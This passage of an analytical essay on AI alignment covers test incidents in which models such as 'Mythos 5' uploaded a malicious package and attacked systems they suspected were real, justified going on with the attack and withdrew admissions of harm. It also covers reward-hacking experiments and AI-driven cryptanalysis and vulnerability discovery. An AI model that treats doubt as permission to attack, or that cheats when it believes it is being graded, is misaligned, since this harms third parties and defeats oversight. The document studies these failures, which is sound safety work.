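Mythos 5 looks worse. Anthropic replayed the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding evidence that the target was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, compared with 11% without the evidence, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Its conclusion about the target evidently did not determine what it did. It gave up that route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

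So Mythos 5 had some aversion to attacking real systems, but it treated any remaining doubt about whether a system was real as permission to attack. When it admitted a chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%. Someone who shoots at a target despite thinking there is a 10% chance that people are behind it has a problem with values more than with probability. On this evidence, the fault was largely that the model gave too much weight to finishing its task relative to the risk to others, and it used its reasoning to justify continuing.

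An internal research model falls between these. It wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided it was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of that period. When Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped every time. When the instructions offered a way to quit without penalty, it also gave up the task within four turns of losing its target in every replay. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but the command did not work. Dewey had wanted systems to check in with people in unfamiliar situations. These two models seem to have been willing to do something similar, but the tests gave them no way to do it.

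Anthropic reports that none of the models developed a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to conceal what it had done, so it is hard to describe any of the incidents as good values turning into bad ones. The models probably put too much weight on finishing the task from the start, and the long run gave that tendency time to take effect. Anthropic found no single cause in training, but adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which suggests that methods for aligning learning can reduce this fault. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to predict their behavior on the real internet.

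### Whether training on reasons carries over

No developer can train a model on every situation that a long chain of reasoning might lead to, so the model's values have to carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to achieve this. The test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

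| Extra training | Misaligned behaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good actions in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Good actions with good reasons (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| Good actions with good reasons (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. This is surprising because the user has to decide what to do in the advice, whereas the model itself acts in the test. The quality of the explanations seems to have been crucial. Misalignment went back up to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the stage at which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. The advice also improved the model's results on a broader audit.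 Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, was trained on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

This supports part of Dewey's view, since a model that learns why people approve of an action generalises better than one that learns only the action. But the reasons in these datasets were short explanations addressed to the user, and the researchers had turned extended thinking off, so the experiments don't test whether values persist over thousands of steps. Anthropic has used these methods, among others, to improve its models since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 is a later model, so it had presumably received this kind of training before it uploaded the malicious package.

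In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Jack Lindsey published for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, the team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training carried over badly, but they showed that better training can carry over further, from giving advice to acting in a fictional dilemma. The break-ins are a reason to doubt that training already carries over far enough.

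What a model believes about its situation may explain some of the disagreement. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents about a different specification of how it should behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, which rewarded cheating. The model cheated enthusiastically on graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It stopped refusing when a prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

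In that experiment, people supplied the false description of the situation. A model that reasons for long enough can produce one itself, and may then keep its good values without applying them to what it is doing. The prompt for Mythos 5 stated that it had no internet access, and the model's own reasoning sustained some version of that belief for more than 1,800 actions, even though most of what it saw contradicted it.

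## Whether deduction can supply dangerous abilities that training left out

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, but this protects people only if the model cannot work out the missing material from the rest of the data. Some subjects make this easier to work out than others. A way to break into a program follows from the program's code, so in principle someone can find it by reasoning alone. Nobody can deduce how quickly a disease spreads from definitions, because that takes observation.

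### Finding flaws without learning

By 2016, programs that used almost no machine learning could find flaws in software. That August, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven computer systems competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in software it had never seen, demonstrate them against its rivals' copies and repair its own copy. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won.

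These systems made heavy use of *constraint solvers*, close relatives of the SAT solver, which look for values that meet a list of conditions. The technique works roughly like this:

1. Treat the program's input as an unknown, x, instead of choosing a value for it.
2. Follow one path through the code and write down what x must satisfy at each branch.
3. Add the condition under which something goes wrong, such as a crash.
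4. Ask the solver for an x that meets all the conditions, and run the program on it to confirm.

Suppose a program accepts any whole number up to about 4.3 billion and crashes only if 3x + 5 = 1,000,004. A random test has a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting the crash. The solver rearranges the equation and returns 333,333.

Solver-based methods are hard to scale because the number of paths through a program can double at every branch, so 40 branches can give about a trillion. The teams therefore combined solvers with *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) tested the combination on 126 programs from the qualifying round. Fuzzing alone crashed 68 of them, the solver-based method alone crashed 16, and the two together crashed 77.

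Filtering training data could not have prevented this, because the systems got the information they needed from the target program. They also had no aims of their own. Their builders decided what counted as a flaw, and the solver only solved equations. The ability is still dangerous if someone uses it on other people's software, so the contest is good evidence that deduction can supply dangerous abilities without any learned aim. But the ability was limited. Mayhem later played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last, probably because people were better at choosing which parts of a program to examine. Language models can now supply some of that judgement, as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests showed.

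### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A surprising result of autumn 2026 also concerns the problem that SAT solvers work on. In *3-SAT*, the formula consists of brackets that each join at most three variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Better methods take roughly 1.3ⁿ steps, which is about 10¹¹ for 100 variables, but each further variable still multiplies the work by about 1.3.

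The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that the multiplier cannot be brought arbitrarily close to 1. Ryan Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, frames the question as whether 3-SAT can be solved in 2^(εn) steps for every ε above 0. An algorithm that refutes the hypothesis is *subexponential*. For any number c above 1, such as 1.1 or 1.01, it takes fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough.

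OpenAI and Anthropic both announced subexponential-time algorithms for 3-SAT on 26 October. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, an internal OpenAI model found its proof on 16 October and OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on the same date, with no human input. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

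Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The O stands for an unstated constant. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would be the following share of n.

| Number of variables | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ | 75% |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 50% |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 31% |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 6% |

A refutation requires only that the share fall towards zero, and it does. But nobody will ever write down a formula with 2¹⁰²⁴ variables, because the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

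The slow fall comes from how the algorithm works, which *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) examines in detail. Anthropic's version turns 3-SAT into a sum over a network of K nodes. Every pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and every node has a table that gives a number for each combination of its strings. The task is to multiply the nodes' numbers together and add up the products over all possible strings. The algorithm rewrites this as a combination of sums that need less computation, merges the nodes into groups and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each level divides the exponent by about √2 but squares the number of nodes required. If the smallest network has 16 nodes, dividing the exponent by 8 takes six levels and a network of 16⁶⁴ = 2²⁵⁶ nodes.

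Majdoddin calculated that the bound Anthropic proved starts to beat the best existing methods for general 3-SAT at about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. Improvements lower the exponent to an estimated 8.6 billion. In an easier case, with as many brackets as variables, the improved method beats existing methods from about 2⁴²⁰ brackets. Majdoddin also estimates that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can beat existing methods in general below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The main version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility until n exceeds 2 to the power of about 10.9 billion.

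The models deduced the algorithm in the strict sense, because it follows from the definition of 3-SAT and established mathematics without any new data. They learned the mathematics in training and, presumably, a sense of which ideas to try. One step in Anthropic's construction relies on vertex algebras, a subject with roots in theoretical physics. Ordinary computation mattered mainly for checking the proof, which Lean could verify without running the algorithm.

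Nobody knew this algorithm, so no filter could have removed it from the training data. The refutation is therefore strong evidence that a trained system can use deduction to gain abilities that its training did not contain, but it is weak evidence about danger because this ability has no practical use.

### What follows from the refutation

Other researchers soon drew further conclusions from the two papers. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), every problem with a suitable translation into 3-SAT now has a subexponential algorithm. One example is finding the largest group of people in a network among whom no two know each other. When a problem requires the solution to be a connected group, however, the natural translation uses about n log n variables, and the speedup disappears. Strassle's *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential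 Deterministic Time* (2026) extends the result to nondeterministic machines, idealised computers that can guess correctly whenever they have a choice. An ordinary computer can now imitate t steps of such a machine in slightly fewer than 2ᵗ steps.

Majdoddin points out that either refutation also disproves a separate conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, although neither company's paper mentions this. A logically omniscient reader would have known it immediately, but real readers had to notice the connection, as they would have to notice a dangerous consequence. A company that checks a model's published result for hazards has therefore not necessarily checked everything that follows from it.

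The damage to existing theory is smaller than it first appeared. Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. Brunner and colleagues show that many of those arguments still hold, with a tiny loss, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99), which the new algorithms do not reach.

NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* explains that the refutation does not break any encryption in use. For example, someone could translate the search for an RSA key's secret primes into 3-SAT, but for a standard 617-digit key the smaller prime alone has about 1,024 unknown bits. At that size the new algorithms are no better than trying everything, which would take about 2¹⁰²⁴ attempts. The number field sieve, which has been public for decades, needs very roughly 2¹¹⁷ steps for the same key.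 The companies also have not settled whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even a proof that P equals NP would threaten encryption only if the methods were fast enough in practice. Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody would notice immediate consequences (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

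### Where the NSA's numbers came from

A smaller result from the same month is closer to the case of a developer who withholds a fact. *Elliptic-curve cryptography* protects much of the internet's traffic using the mathematics of certain curves. In 2000 the US standards institute NIST adopted a set of curves built from starting numbers, called seeds, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected the agency had picked seeds that gave it a secret way to break the cryptography. Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, recalled making the seeds from a joke phrase, but he died in 2023 and left no record of the phrase.

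An internal Claude model found the real origin of the published seeds in under half an hour, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). It set the joke phrase aside and guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. It then wrote a program that compared 34 combinations of generators with the seeds. In several seeds, the top bits of every 32-bit block were zero, which is typical of the lrand48 generator. The chance of this happening by accident was one in 5,810.

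A coincidence at those odds is only a clue, so the model went on to recover the generator's internal state. According to news.at's *P-256 und die NSA*, it could try every possibility for some curves. For others, the seeds preserved too little of each output, so it used a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in a grid of points. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on 16 August 1997. Anyone can use the recovered values to reproduce all 160 bits of the seed. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, confirmed the result.

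The model's guess about the generator came from learning, since it required knowing what programmers used in the 1990s. Recovering the state was deduction, and ordinary code carried out most of it. The guess made the search much smaller. A joke phrase could be almost anything, but 1997 had only 31.5 million seconds. Testing 2,000 candidates for each second means about 63 billion tests, which an ordinary computer can manage.

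The model recovered a fact that was not in any training data, because nobody had written it down. The seeds contained enough information to identify it. This fact is reassuring, because such a simple procedure leaves little room for a deliberate weakness. But the same kind of reasoning could expose a secret key generated as carelessly. The model could not explain the seed of one other curve, or how the NSA chose the base points (another published ingredient) of four curves, including P-256.

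### Records and warnings in cryptography

The RSA records of September 2026 involved much less deduction. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number anyone had publicly factored had been 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines.

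The mathematics was old and public. The agents contributed engineering skill, which they had learned, and the rest was a very large amount of computation. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, factoring an 896-bit number takes about 7 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of such chips. A standard 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number, so better engineering alone will not make it possible to factor one.

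A new mathematical idea could supply a dangerous ability that training left out, and at the end of November it became clear that AI systems were producing new mathematical ideas. Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. NIST has chosen two systems of this kind to replace RSA and elliptic curves once large quantum computers exist. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi recounts that unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these problems faster than any earlier method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is much slower than existing attacks. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said that running it against lattice systems would take unrealistic computing resources. The other three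 papers made a different family of lattice systems look safer.

On 2 December, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information. But the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement the same day that the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The agencies did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Several cryptographers suspected that P-256, a widely used cryptographic standard, was among them. Within days, Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from it, and Chrome will show a full-page warning for sites that use it after 15 March. A little over half of the web certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according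 to *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, thought the discoveries had probably "partially weakened" a family of curves, but he saw no sign of a practical break.

The details are secret, so outsiders can't say how much of this was deduction. But the definition of P-256 has been public since 2000, so an attack on its mathematics would follow from published information. If the discoveries are what cryptographers suspect, they are the best real example so far of AI deducing a dangerous ability. Removing texts about code-breaking from the training data would not have prevented this unless the model also lost the mathematics it needs for harmless work.

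A new method of breaking encryption can also expose old messages. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A method that a model deduces in 2030 could therefore expose messages from 2026, even if everyone changes their encryption the same day.

Deduction can find an attack only where one exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* revives Impagliazzo's old worry that there may be no secure way for strangers to agree on a secret over a public channel. If there is no such way, better reasoning will eventually break every system that tries, and if there is one, attacks by AI will show which systems deserve trust. The cryptographer Matthew Green took the more hopeful view in July (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already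 choosing replacements for its old systems.

### Knowledge withheld from training

Filtering is more likely to work when the dangerous knowledge consists of observations. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with relevant documents removed. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, then a trained classifier to select which ones to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

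The filtered models lacked knowledge of biological threats but showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats, and the models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps. When models have learned the material and then received safety training, a few dozen steps of further training are usually enough to undo the safety training. This difference matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can retrain them.

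However, the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in their prompt, as it might if they had a search tool. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to reason with them. A model with internet access could probably look up the missing facts more easily than it could deduce them.

An earlier experiment shows that a model can recover a fact from hints in its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on documents that gave only the distances between known cities and an unnamed city, identified by a code number. Afterwards, a model could report that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or having the distances in its prompt.

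If the city is 344 kilometres from London and 878 from Berlin, it must be at one of two points, and one of those is in the North Sea. A filter that removed every mention of the city's name would therefore have left enough information to identify it. The researchers found similar results with other hidden facts. Models that had seen only the results of individual coin flips, for instance, could say whether the coin was biased. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated structures.

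In this experiment the inference took place during training, so it was a kind of learning. A developer who tested the finished model could have found the recovered fact. If a model instead deduces the fact while answering a question, the developer may have tested weights that do not contain it.

The two experiments are fairly consistent with each other. Scattered hints can replace a missing document if they determine the answer, as the distances did for Paris and the seeds did for the NSA's clock. For practical knowledge, the hints often don't determine the answer. Suppose a manufacturing process has ten steps and general science narrows each to three plausible methods. That leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions of the process, and a model can't tell by reasoning alone which one works. Someone who can test each step separately needs at most 30 experiments. The filter therefore gives much better protection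 against a model that can only reason than against one that can also run experiments or advise someone who does.

How far this protection extends to the best current models is uncertain. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and had no training in long chains of reasoning, and the ones in *Connecting the Dots* are now more than two years old. A strong reasoner might narrow those three methods per step to one or two. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle this either, because a human or AI mathematician can check a conclusion without a laboratory.

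### Abilities that nobody has tested

Deduction can evidently give a system abilities that training left out, at least in mathematics and software. These abilities make the system more dangerous to use without making it misaligned, as in the example of factoring an RSA key for a thief.

This matters for misalignment because people learn about a system's dispositions by testing it, and a test covers only the options the system had at the time. Suppose developers give a model exam questions and keep the answers in an encrypted file on the same computer. The model answers the questions honestly in 1,000 trials. If it could not have read the file, those trials show almost nothing about whether it would cheat. Suppose it later works out how to decrypt the file. Its weights and aims may be unchanged, but it can now cheat in a way that no test covered.

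In this example, deduction made an existing aim matter without adding a new one, much as a larger search exposed the flaw in a planner's scoring. Whether this is a failure of aligned learning depends on what the learning method was meant to guarantee. The method succeeded if it was meant to guarantee only good behaviour in situations like the tests, but if it was meant to guarantee a system with no objectionable aims at all, it had failed before any deduction took place.

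Developers can reduce the gap before the ability appears. They can give the model the password to the encrypted file, or a tool that appears to break the encryption, and watch what it does. They can also test it with as much reasoning time and as many tools as users will have. Both approaches require someone to think of the ability in advance. The experts who doubted that 3-SAT had a subexponential algorithm, for example, would have had no reason to test how a model behaves with one.
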